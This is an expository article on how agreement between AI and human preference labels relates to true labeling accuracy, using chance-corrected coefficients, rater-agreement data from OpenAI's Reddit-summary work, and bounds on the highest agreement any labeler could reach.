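# Estimating the true accuracy of AI preference labels when human labels are unreliable

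## What a match between AI and human preference labels measures

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. The prompt might be a Reddit post with a request to summarize it, and the responses two candidate summaries. The prompt and responses together are called a pair. Developers of language models collect these labels in very large numbers because no simple rule captures what makes one summary, or one piece of advice, better than another. AI models now supply many of the labels, and developers usually check them by counting how often they match human ones. Because human raters also make mistakes, this match rate can differ noticeably from the share of pairs on which the AI model was right.

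### Preference labels and AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the labels first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the reward. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that the first response is the better one:

P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

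If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the probability that the first is preferred is 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to raise this probability for the response labeled as better. A further round of training then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high rewards. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labeled pairs. Both methods train on wrong labels in the same way as correct ones.

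An AI model can label preferences in place of a human rater. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave a Google language model instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and recorded the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". The order of the summaries affects such models' answers, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They estimated that these AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

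Few developers could pay people to label all the data now used for training. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs. Human raters took part in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, and AI models did all the labeling and filtering of the rest. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) traces the labels behind two openly documented model families, Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu 3's preference data. For Olmo 3, an AI model judged about half the pairs. The developers built the other half without comparing answers, by labeling a large model's answer as better and a much smaller model's answer as worse. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude produces "rankings of possible responses" for training later versions of itself. These are all examples of AI feedback, which means labels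 or scores from one model that are used to train or evaluate another.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is the share of pairs on which two labelers give the same label. Accuracy is the share on which one labeler gives the true label. Four symbols keep them apart:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | agreement between two human raters |
| *c* | agreement between the AI labeler and the human reference |
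| *p* | accuracy of a human rater |
| *q* | accuracy of the AI labeler |

The human reference is the set of human labels that the AI labeler has to match. It can be one rater's labels, a majority vote, or labels decided by another person after raters disagreed. The following ten invented pairs use a single rater's labels as the reference and also show the true labels, which are never visible in practice.

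| Pair | True label | Rater | AI labeler | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | yes |
| 2 | B | B | B | yes |
| 3 | B | A | B | no |
| 4 | A | A | A | yes |
| 5 | B | B | B | yes |
| 6 | A | B | A | no |
| 7 | A | A | A | yes |
| 8 | B | B | B | yes |
| 9 | B | A | A | yes |
| 10 | B | B | B | yes |

The rater is right on seven pairs (*p* = 70%), the AI labeler is right on nine (*q* = 90%), and their labels match on eight (*c* = 80%). Scoring the AI labeler against the rater's labels would count its correct labels on pairs 3 and 6 as errors and its only mistake, on pair 9, as correct.

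Without the true-label column, the table shows what a real study has. The two remaining columns are consistent with many different sets of true labels. The rater may have been right on all ten pairs, which would make the AI labeler 80% accurate, or the AI labeler may have been right on all ten and the rater wrong on the two mismatches. Both could even be wrong on all eight pairs where they match. But because the two labelers are right or wrong together whenever their labels match, their accuracies, *p* and *q*, can differ by no more than the share of mismatches, here 20 points.

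*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) distinguishes a classifier's accuracy against an "oracle" label that nobody observes from its agreement with human labels, and criticizes many benchmarks for treating the two as the same. Many still report agreement as accuracy. Lee and colleagues score their AI labeler 1 when it matches the human preference and 0 when it does not, and call the average an accuracy. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, also reports that its AI judge "achieves 92.67% accuracy" against human labels, though it collected those labels more carefully. At least two people marked each of 300 answers correct or incorrect, and a third settled disagreements where necessary. Other papers use better wording, such as *DSArena* (2026), which compares three AI judges with human votes on 500 pairs of data-science reports and calls the result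 agreement, and *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which describes human preference labels as "a noisy target" for an AI judge to match.

### Three meanings of the true label

Somebody has to decide what belongs in the true-label column, and there are at least three reasonable candidates.

The true label can identify the response that better meets a written standard. Liu and colleagues gave their raters a protocol with guidelines for each kind of task. They told raters to use a search engine when a label depended on facts, and to have an AI model run the code when the label depended on whether a program worked. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader standard, which Claude uses when it ranks responses.

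The correct label can instead be defined as the response that most people in a given population would choose, such as Reddit users or the customers of a particular product. This definition is meaningless unless the population is specified. It also counts raters who sincerely prefer the less popular response as inaccurate, even though they made no mistake.

The true label can also be defined as the response that careful experts settle on after discussion. Discussion, unlike a vote, lets one expert point out an error that the others missed. Lee and colleagues lean toward experts for medicine, law and employment, where they would treat trained people who follow strict policies as the gold standard. This approach combines expert judgment with a written standard.

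A written standard, a majority of readers and a panel of experts can disagree about the same pair of summaries. Suppose a woman writes on Reddit that her flatmate is two months behind with the rent, and asks whether to tell the landlord. Summary A reads well and includes her question, but says the flatmate is three months behind. Summary B gets every fact right but omits the question. A written standard that treats factual errors as the worst fault favors B. Most Reddit readers would probably choose A, since few of them would check the number. A panel of experienced editors would find the error and argue about it, but might still choose A because a summary without the question misses the point of the post. If the post also said that the landlord can evict after three months, the error would matter much more, and the panel would likely switch to B while the readers still chose A.

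So *p* and *q* have no values until someone has chosen a definition. The same file of AI labels might be 85% accurate as a prediction of what readers like and 65% accurate against the written standard. An analyst who chooses after seeing the results can choose the flattering number, which is one reason to choose first. Another is practical: estimating what a population prefers takes a sample of that population, and no number of extra votes from it will show which summary meets the standard. (For some pairs there may be no single right answer under any definition, a possibility that *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* defends for the classification of texts generally.)

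### Kappa and alpha

Two labelers who guess at random will still match some of the time. Chance-corrected coefficients allow for this, and the best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeler uses each label. In the ten pairs above, the rater and the AI labeler each chose A five times. If their choices were independent, both would choose A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both would choose B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

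Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). It calculates expected disagreement from all raters' pooled labels, and it works with any number of raters, even when some labels are missing. For the ten pairs, alpha is 0.62, slightly above kappa because of an adjustment for small samples. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, prefer alpha to kappa, partly because kappa can rise when two raters differ systematically in how often they use each label.

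Kappa's correction for chance agreement is useful when one label is much more common than the other. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an AI judge assessed whether responses contained a faithful description. It called all 105 responses faithful, which matched the human labels on 102 and missed all three inaccurate responses. Agreement was 97%, but kappa was zero. Preference labels are rarely this unbalanced. If the order of the two responses is random and at least one labeler picks A and B equally often, chance agreement is one half and kappa is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the agreement rate. Kappa then adds no information beyond *c*.

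Neither coefficient can supply an accuracy, since both come entirely from the columns a study can observe. Suppose the rater in the table had been right on every pair. The AI labeler's accuracy would drop from 90% to 80%, and kappa would still be 0.6. Passonneau and Carpenter (2013), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, put the difficulty as "two wrongs make a right": a mistake that two raters share counts as agreement. Two raters who always gave the wrong one of two labels would have a perfect score. Accurate raters can also score badly. Take a task where 95% of items belong in one category, and two raters who are each 90% accurate and err independently. They agree on 82% of items, but chance agreement is 76%, so kappa is only about 0.25. (Passonneau and Carpenter give −0.053 for this case, having put the raters' accuracy where their agreement belongs. Their point survives the correction.)

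These coefficients measure whether the labels are reproducible. Hayes and Krippendorff list stability, reproducibility and accuracy as separate kinds of reliability, and agreement among independent observers tests reproducibility, which is whether another group of raters with the same instructions would produce the same labels. Even this interpretation is harder to justify when one of the labelers is a machine. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that alpha assumes interchangeable raters, which people and AI models are not, and that corrections for chance deal with random errors, whereas machine errors tend to be systematic.

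*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares an AI judge with human raters on labels for whether a response broke a given rule. The judge agreed with the raters 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). *EUDAIMONIA* concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with one another. The figures support that conclusion, but they would support it equally well if the judge and the raters tended to make the same mistakes.

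### From a match rate to an accuracy

The AI labeler that Lee and colleagues tested on Reddit summaries matched human labels 78% of the time. How often was it right?

If the human labels are never wrong, an AI labeler that matches them on 78% of pairs is 78% accurate. If the match rate is still 78% but the human labels are right on only 85% of pairs, the AI labeler's accuracy depends on how it labels the 15% that the humans got wrong. If it labels all of those correctly, they account for 15 of the 22 points of mismatch, its own errors account for the other 7, and its accuracy is 93%. If it repeats every human mistake, all 22 points of mismatch are its own errors, the shared mistakes add another 15, and its accuracy is 63%.

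Most methods for estimating accuracy from agreement close this gap by assuming conditional independence, which means that for a given true label, one labeler's being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Two good raters will still often give the same label, because both are following the truth. The assumption applies only to their errors. If two raters are each wrong on 20% of pairs, the second should also be wrong on 20% of the pairs the first gets wrong, so both will be wrong on 4% of all pairs.

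The assumption that labelers err independently can fail because some pairs are hard for everyone. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of names in a text that are hard to recognize as names, which several annotators miss. Labelers can also have similar tastes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that features of a response's citations seem to sway human and AI judges in similar ways in some datasets and in different ways in others. When people and an AI labeler tend to favor the same wrong responses, a match between them is weaker evidence that either is right.

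If we assume conditional independence, the range from 63% to 93% shrinks to a single value, but only if we already know that the human labels are right 85% of the time. We made up that figure. In practice, a rater's accuracy *p* is as hard to observe as the AI labeler's *q*, but a study can directly measure *a*, how often two people who see the same pair choose the same response.

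## How often human raters agree about summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, the data on which Google later tested its AI labels. OpenAI measured *a* for summaries in unusual detail. When two of its hired raters labeled the same pair, they chose the same summary 72% of the time. An appendix gives rates from about 65% to about 95% for other combinations of people and pairs.

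### How OpenAI's raters worked

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then wrote instructions for raters hired through a freelancing platform and two labeling companies. New raters completed paid training on a shared set of summary pairs. For some pairs, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

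For each pair, a rater first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The rater then read the post and marked a 9-point scale running from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with capturing the essence of the post, then clarity, then accuracy, but gave no firm rules for weighing one against another.

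Most pairs received a single label because the researchers wanted as many labeled pairs as possible. About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used this overlap to find weak raters and to show raters where they had disagreed. The researchers fired the lowest performers. Raters could also discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room.

The 72% comes from trained, screened raters who talked to one another, all of which should push agreement up. An untrained crowd might agree less on the same pairs. Stiennon and colleagues also trained the raters toward the researchers' own judgment of what makes a good summary. If the raters picked up a quirk of the researchers' taste, that would count as agreement too.

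### Agreement by rater and by pair

The published rates differ in who was compared and on what. The margins are one standard error.

| People compared | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | Both summaries from one supervised model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | Both summaries from one supervised model | 73% ± 4 |
| Raters with researchers | Training data (estimate) | 73% ± 3 |
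| Raters with each other | Training data | 72% |
| Raters with researchers | Final tests against human-written summaries | 73% ± 3 |
| Raters with each other | Final tests against human-written summaries | 73% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | Hardest pairs | about 65% |
| Researchers with each other | Easiest pairs | about 80% |
| Researchers with each other | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

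These rates don't account for how confident each rater was, and they exclude comparisons where either rater was indifferent. Raters are most likely to be indifferent when two summaries are close in quality, so the rates would probably be lower if everyone had been forced to choose.

In the first two rows, hired raters agreed with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with each other, but the four-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be chance. The second row matters more for anyone who wants to treat a researcher's label as the truth. Although the researchers set the standard, two of them chose different summaries on about a quarter of these pairs.

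Agreement rose to 95% after discussion, but that figure can't be used as a rate for independent raters, because people who have talked a pair over no longer give two separate opinions. Combining separate labels helped less. On training pairs with enough overlap, one rater's label matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the most common of three labels matched 77% of the time. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from individual mistakes that a vote can cancel.

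Agreement depended heavily on the type of pair. The hardest pairs compared two summaries sampled with high randomness from the same model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to produce summaries people like. The easiest compared a summary from a model without that training with the one written by the post's author. Agreement between raters and researchers varied even more, from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

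The overall agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. In the label counts published by Stiennon and colleagues, about 44% of the training labels compared a model's summary with the human-written one, and about 13% compared two summaries from the same reinforcement-trained model. Suppose the researchers' agreement rates of 80% and 65% held for easy and hard pairs like these. A test set with equal numbers of each would give 72.5% agreement, and one with nine hard pairs for every easy one would give 66.5%, even if the same people labeled both sets with equal care.

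### Pairs with many labels

A few of OpenAI's summary pairs received enough labels to show how much raters disagreed. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe two pairs with 22 votes each. In one, both summaries were about whether a road trip across the US should go to places from the writer's childhood or to new ones, and the votes split 11 to 11. In the other, the writer was dating a married man who still lived with his wife. In one summary, it was clear that her friends didn't support her, while the other contained a muddled sentence about what friends "see when they look at me". All 22 raters chose the clear one. Gooding and Mansoor attribute the difference in agreement to the gap in quality between the summaries in each pair.

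If we draw two of the 22 raters at random, they agree 48% of the time on the road-trip pair and always on the other. The average over the two pairs is 74%, close to the rate for the whole corpus. But the rate would also be about 73% (0.84² + 0.16²) if raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, so we can't tell from the average whether raters disagree a little on most pairs or split evenly on a few.

That sum also shows why agreement is easy to confuse with the share of raters in the majority. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) analyzes 3,217 OpenAI pairs that have at least two labels each and 7.56 on average. On average, 84% of a pair's raters chose the more popular summary. This is compatible with the 72% agreement rate, because two people drawn from an 84% majority and a 16% minority will often choose different summaries.

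Some splits come from how people weigh different faults. Stiennon and colleagues show a pair about a bride who dreads shopping for wedding dresses because her mother left when she was 14. One summary wrongly says that she has doubts about trying on dresses, but gives a broader picture of her troubles. The other is accurate and mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three the second. (The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the trade-off, so it is not typical.)

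### Experts and crowd workers

Agreement can depend as much on who the raters are as on which pairs of summaries they compare. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarization to rate the same 1,600 news summaries, produced by 16 systems. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

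Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then reviewed scores that differed from another expert's by more than two points. They could see each other's scores as they did this, and alpha rose to 0.71. Like the OpenAI researchers' 95%, this figure measures agreement after people have compared their judgments. Coherence and relevance remained the criteria the experts disagreed on most.

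The crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did in their first round, but the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. If the experts are taken as the standard, the crowd workers agreed moderately well on the wrong scores. For example, one summary of a story about a palace guard got its facts right but included the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently treating the repetition as partly a factual error.

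Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared the crowd's median score with the experts' median for each criterion. Alpha was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. A negative value means that the groups disagreed more than chance would predict. Differences in how the groups used the scale probably explain part of this disagreement. The experts gave most summaries a 5 for fluency, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion. The crowd also scored the four criteria much alike, as if rating one general impression. These alphas can't be compared directly with those of Fabbri and colleagues, who compared individual raters and used a different measure of distance between scores.

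Preference labels show a milder version of the same problem. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses to general requests. Two crowd workers and two screened experts labeled each pair and could call it a tie. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. This is much higher than OpenAI's 28% disagreement, but some of those pairs will be ones where one expert declared a tie and the other had a preference, which OpenAI's figure excludes.

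Jha first compared the pools on only the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Including all the pairs requires a rule for what label to give a pool that is divided. The share of opposite winners then ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule, even though the raters' labels were the same.

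AI judges can agree more with crowd workers or more with experts. All three models that Jha tested agreed with the crowd majority more than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The two models that Haldar and colleagues tested on SummEval were much closer to the experts than to the crowd on every criterion except fluency. Crowd workers evidently do different jobs in different datasets, so a result about agreement with the crowd in one dataset can't be assumed to hold in another.

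### Questions and filters

The same raters can agree at quite different rates about the same summaries, depending on what they are asked to judge. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), raters compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by an OpenAI model. Alpha was 0.32 when they judged which was more informative and 0.07 when they judged which they preferred overall. If raters used the two answers about equally often and had no ties, those values correspond to raw agreement of roughly 66% and 54%. Overall, the raters were evenly divided between the writers and the model, but individual raters clearly favored one or the other, which the study attributes to taste in style.

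*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Three crowd raters assessed each set of six summaries, and the researchers monitored alpha against a minimum of 0.7. The raters scored four qualities and ranked all six summaries, which is a different task from choosing between two. The figure is also partly a result of quality control, because the researchers set a minimum.

Removing difficult cases has a similar effect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, reports a weighted kappa above 0.8 in every subset. (Weighted kappa penalizes a small difference in the strength of preference much less than a reversal.) But the developers had already filtered out weak raters, outlying labels and samples with high disagreement, so the 0.8 is weak evidence of how often two people would agree on a fresh, unfiltered batch.

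People do not always agree with their own earlier judgments, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", and the researchers kept only the first kind for testing models. The sample is small and the task isn't summarization, but the result suggests that some disagreement between two raters would remain even if one person had made both judgments.

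Gooding and Mansoor tested whether to remove such pairs from training data. They made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the OpenAI pairs with more than one label. MAX had the pairs with the highest agreement, MIN had those with the lowest, DIST had a balanced spread of agreement levels, and RAND was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The DIST model matched human choices most often, and the MIN model clearly did worst, probably because MIN was full of near-even splits and the model learned little from its labels.

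They also compared the reward models' scores with the SummEval experts' ratings. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| MIN | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| DIST | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| RAND | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that training on pairs with a range of agreement works better than training on those with the most agreement, because a model may learn only superficial signs of quality from pairs that everyone finds easy. The evidence against training mainly on near-ties is strong. The evidence for DIST over MAX is weaker, since DIST did much worse on consistency, the criterion that covers factual errors. Gooding and Mansoor also report that DIST and RAND had similar mixes of agreement,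 yet their consistency scores were 0.35 and 0.69. Such a large gap between two similar sets suggests that chance strongly affects these scores. Still, their conclusion is compatible with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that dropping low-confidence labels, or the labels of raters who agreed less with others, did not improve their reward models. A developer can therefore have good reasons to train on pairs that would lower the published agreement rate.

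### Finding a fair comparison for an AI labeler

An AI labeler that matches human labels on 75% of pairs would look better than a person when compared with the 65% agreement OpenAI's researchers reached on their hardest pairs, but worse when compared with the 80% they reached on their easiest. These comparisons are meaningful only if the AI labeler was tested on the same kind of pairs, and the safest way to ensure that is to use the same pairs. The human raters should also come from the same pool and answer the same question as those who supplied the human reference.

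The rule for ties needs the same care. Suppose two raters label 100 pairs of summaries. They both pick a summary on 70 pairs and make the same choice on 52 of those. Both are indifferent on another 10 pairs, and only one is indifferent on the last 20.

| Rule for ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Leave out any pair with an indifferent rater | 52 of 70, or 74% |
| Treat a tie as a third possible label | 62 of 100, or 62% |
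| Give half credit when only one rater is indifferent | 72 of 100, or 72% |

When an AI labeler always picks a side, scoring it against one rater excludes only the pairs on which that rater was indifferent. Human agreement under the first rule also excludes the pairs on which the second rater was indifferent, so the human rate comes from a somewhat easier set. An analyst can fix this by scoring the AI labeler only on the 70 pairs where both people made a choice.

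Many preference datasets don't allow a matched comparison because no two raters labeled the same items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists two widely used datasets, Anthropic's HH and PRISM, as having one rater per prompt. Its own dataset, Community Alignment, has at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts. But those raters chose among four responses, so two people picking at random would agree only 25% of the time, and an agreement rate from this data could not serve as a benchmark for choices between two responses. When a dataset has no overlap, a matched comparison requires collecting second labels on a sample of the pairs.

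The sample used to measure agreement need not be large. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data with AI models, took all its agreement measurements on the same 300 randomly selected examples. People agreed with each other almost 80% of the time. Agreement between people and AI labelers was close to 80% or higher, and reached 90.33% in one case.

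## The highest agreement with human labels that any labeler could reach

An AI system can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels and with an AI pipeline on 95.7%. Many researchers still assume that human agreement limits how well a system can score. In 2017, Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quoted six papers on language processing that call human agreement an upper bound on a system's performance. None of the six cited a source for this, and a professional search service couldn't find one, but the search did find 20 systems that had scored above the human figure. *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026) still describes the agreement between its two annotators as "a human ceiling".

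The agreement ceiling is the highest expected agreement with a given human reference that any labeler could reach. It is usually higher than *a*, and knowing *a* alone gives only a range for the ceiling.

### Why a steady labeler can beat a second rater

If 83% of raters prefer summary A and 17% prefer summary B, two raters drawn at random agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). A labeler that always answers A matches a random rater 83% of the time. A second rater does worse because he or she picks B 17% of the time, and most raters prefer A.

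For any pair, let *s* be the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the first response. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines this quantity as an average over the whole population of raters, which also allows for people who would answer differently on another day. Then:

*a* = average over pairs of *s*² + (1 − *s*)²

agreement ceiling against one random rater = average over pairs of max(*s*, 1 − *s*)

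The second formula is one minus a standard result, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) gives that error rate as the average of min(*s*, 1 − *s*), which here is the share of raters in the minority.

| Raters' split on a pair | Two raters agree | Best possible labeler agrees with a rater |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
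| 60–40 | 52% | 60% |
| 70–30 | 58% | 70% |
| 83–17 | 72% | 83% |
| 90–10 | 82% | 90% |
| 100–0 | 100% | 100% |

A model can gain this advantage even when it learns from the inconsistent raters. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who labeled items positive or negative with a probability that depended on a single number. Each annotator labeled half of a 1,000-item training set, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. On new items, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with them averaged about 0.35. The model's kappa was higher because it always gave the more likely label, which the annotators sometimes did not. In further simulations, the model's kappa fell below the annotators' only when they relied enough on information that the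 model lacked.

### The range that human-human agreement allows

The algebra is easier with the margin *d*, the difference between the two shares of raters. A split of 83 to 17 has a margin of 0.66, a unanimous pair has a margin of 1 and an even split has a margin of 0. On a single pair,

two raters agree with probability (1 + *d*²) / 2

the best labeler agrees with a rater with probability (1 + *d*) / 2

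Because *d* is between 0 and 1, *d*² is never larger than *d*. So the best labeler does at least as well as a second rater on every pair, and the ceiling can't be lower than *a*. The ceiling equals *a* only if raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

For the upper end, averaging the first formula over pairs shows that the average of *d*² is 2*a* − 1. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the average margin can't exceed √(2*a* − 1). Putting that into the second formula gives

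*a* ≤ agreement ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

The ceiling reaches the upper end of its range only if every pair has the same margin. When raters use both labels equally often, 2*a* − 1 is also the human-human kappa, so a ceiling expressed as a kappa lies between κ and √κ. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, this range is 0.16 to 0.40, and the model's kappa of 0.35 was close to the upper end. The AI pipeline that agreed with experts on 95.7% of labels was also close to the upper end, since the ceiling is at most 96% when human agreement is 92.6%.

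### Two ways to get 72%

For OpenAI's Reddit summaries, where *a* is 72%, the formula puts the ceiling between 72% and 83%, depending on how the raters' disagreements are spread across the comparisons.

In the first scenario, raters split 83 to 17 on every pair, so each pair has one response that most raters prefer. A labeler that always chose that response would match a random rater 83% of the time.

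In the second case, raters are unanimous on 44% of pairs and choose at random on the other 56%. Two raters always agree on the first group and agree half the time on the second, so their overall agreement is again 72%. No labeler can expect to match more than half of the random labels, so the highest agreement any labeler could expect is also 72%.

An AI labeler that scored 72% would be 11 points short of the maximum in the first case and perfect in the second. We can't distinguish these cases with only two labels per pair, however many pairs there are.

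A third and fourth label can. If every pair splits 83 to 17, the majority of three raters lands on the favorite 92% of the time, since two of the three would have to depart from it together to outvote it. A fourth rater should then match the majority 78% of the time, up from 72% for a single label. If the disagreement comes entirely from coin flips, pooling three labels shouldn't help at all. In general, the expected gain from pooling three labels is

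(average of *d*² − average of *d*⁴) / 4

This is zero in the second case and 6 points in the first, which is the largest gain possible when *a* is 72%.

Pooling three of OpenAI's labels raised the match with a researcher from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues also give four comparisons with another rater in place of the researcher. The last column below applies the formula to each observed rate, assuming that all pairs have the same margin and that exactly three people voted. If raters disagreed only on pairs where they chose at random, the second and third columns would be equal apart from sampling error.

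| Summaries compared | Match with one label | Match with the pooled label | Predicted if all pairs split alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs (extra person a researcher) | 72% | 77% | 78% |
| Smaller supervised model | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 74.4% |
| Larger supervised model | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 76.9% |
| Larger model after reinforcement learning | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 64.5% |
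| Larger supervised model, news articles | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 74.5% ± 6.8 | 72.5% |

Pooling helped in all five rows, so the coin-flip picture is very unlikely to be right. The first picture fits much better, though real pairs must differ somewhat from one another. If the 72% and 77% figures were exact, and the researchers were interchangeable with the raters, the ceiling would be between about 80% and 82%. At the low end, raters would split 87 to 13 on 81% of pairs and evenly on the rest. At the high end, they would be unanimous on 13% of pairs and split 80 to 20 on the rest.

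Those conditions are a lot to assume. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the 77%, and a margin of two points either way would include most of the possibilities of interest. The result also comes from a subset of the training pairs, which may have an unusual mix of easy and hard ones. In the other four rows, some of the votes had more than three raters, which would raise the predictions a little, and the two observed columns may not be based on the same pairs.

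The formula also assumes that all four people come from the same pool, but the fourth person here was a researcher. Suppose the researchers always chose the summary that most raters favored, and single raters did so 72% of the time on every pair. Three pooled labels would then match a researcher 81% of the time. If the researchers often disagreed with the raters' favorite, pooling would help less, and could even hurt. The 77% figure therefore rules out the case in which all disagreement is coin flipping, but it isn't enough to estimate the ceiling to within a point or two. Still, an AI labeler could probably score well above 72% against the labels that OpenAI's raters gave.

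### Majority votes raise the ceiling

So far the human reference has been one rater's label. A majority vote is easier to match because it picks the response most raters prefer more often than a single rater does. The next table shows the expected agreement with references made from different numbers of raters when raters split 83 to 17 on every pair.

| Human reference | Best possible labeler | One more rater |
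|---|---|---|
| One rater | 83% | 72% |
| Majority of three | 92% | 78% |
| Majority of five | 96% | 81% |

If annotators agreed unanimously on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the other 56%, every figure in the table would be 72%, because the majority vote on those other pairs would also be random, however many annotators voted.

An AI labeler that matches the majority of three raters on 78% of pairs has therefore done only as well as one more rater would. Comparing its 78% with the 72% agreement between individual raters would make it look six points better than a person. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. It compares an AI judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts to the correlations between single experts, and concludes that the judge agrees with the group more consistently than the experts agree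 with one another. Any one of those experts might also have correlated more strongly with the average of the other 15 than single experts did with each other.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of human baseline can matter. Nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. An AI judge's agreement with the median rating (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.28, slightly higher than the students' agreement with each other, which was 0.23. But when the researchers compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement rose to 0.40. The judge's shortfall of 0.12 was not statistically significant. In the same comparison on benchmarks for code summaries and commit messages, the best AI judge from each original study also fell below the human baseline overall.

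They also propose a summary score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, where 0 is the agreement expected from random scoring and 1 is the agreement between human raters. Despite the word "ceiling" in the name, the best possible labeler could agree with the raters more closely than they agree with each other.

Comparisons restricted to disputed items need extra care. If an analyst keeps only the pairs on which two particular raters disagreed, those raters' agreement rate is zero by construction, although two other raters might agree on most of the pairs. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human baseline for judging content by 0.43 on the code summaries that had divided the raters most. The researchers then put one of the human raters in the AI judge's place and used the other two to pick the disputed summaries. The human judge also seemed to beat the baseline, by 0.48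 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on summaries of Python code.

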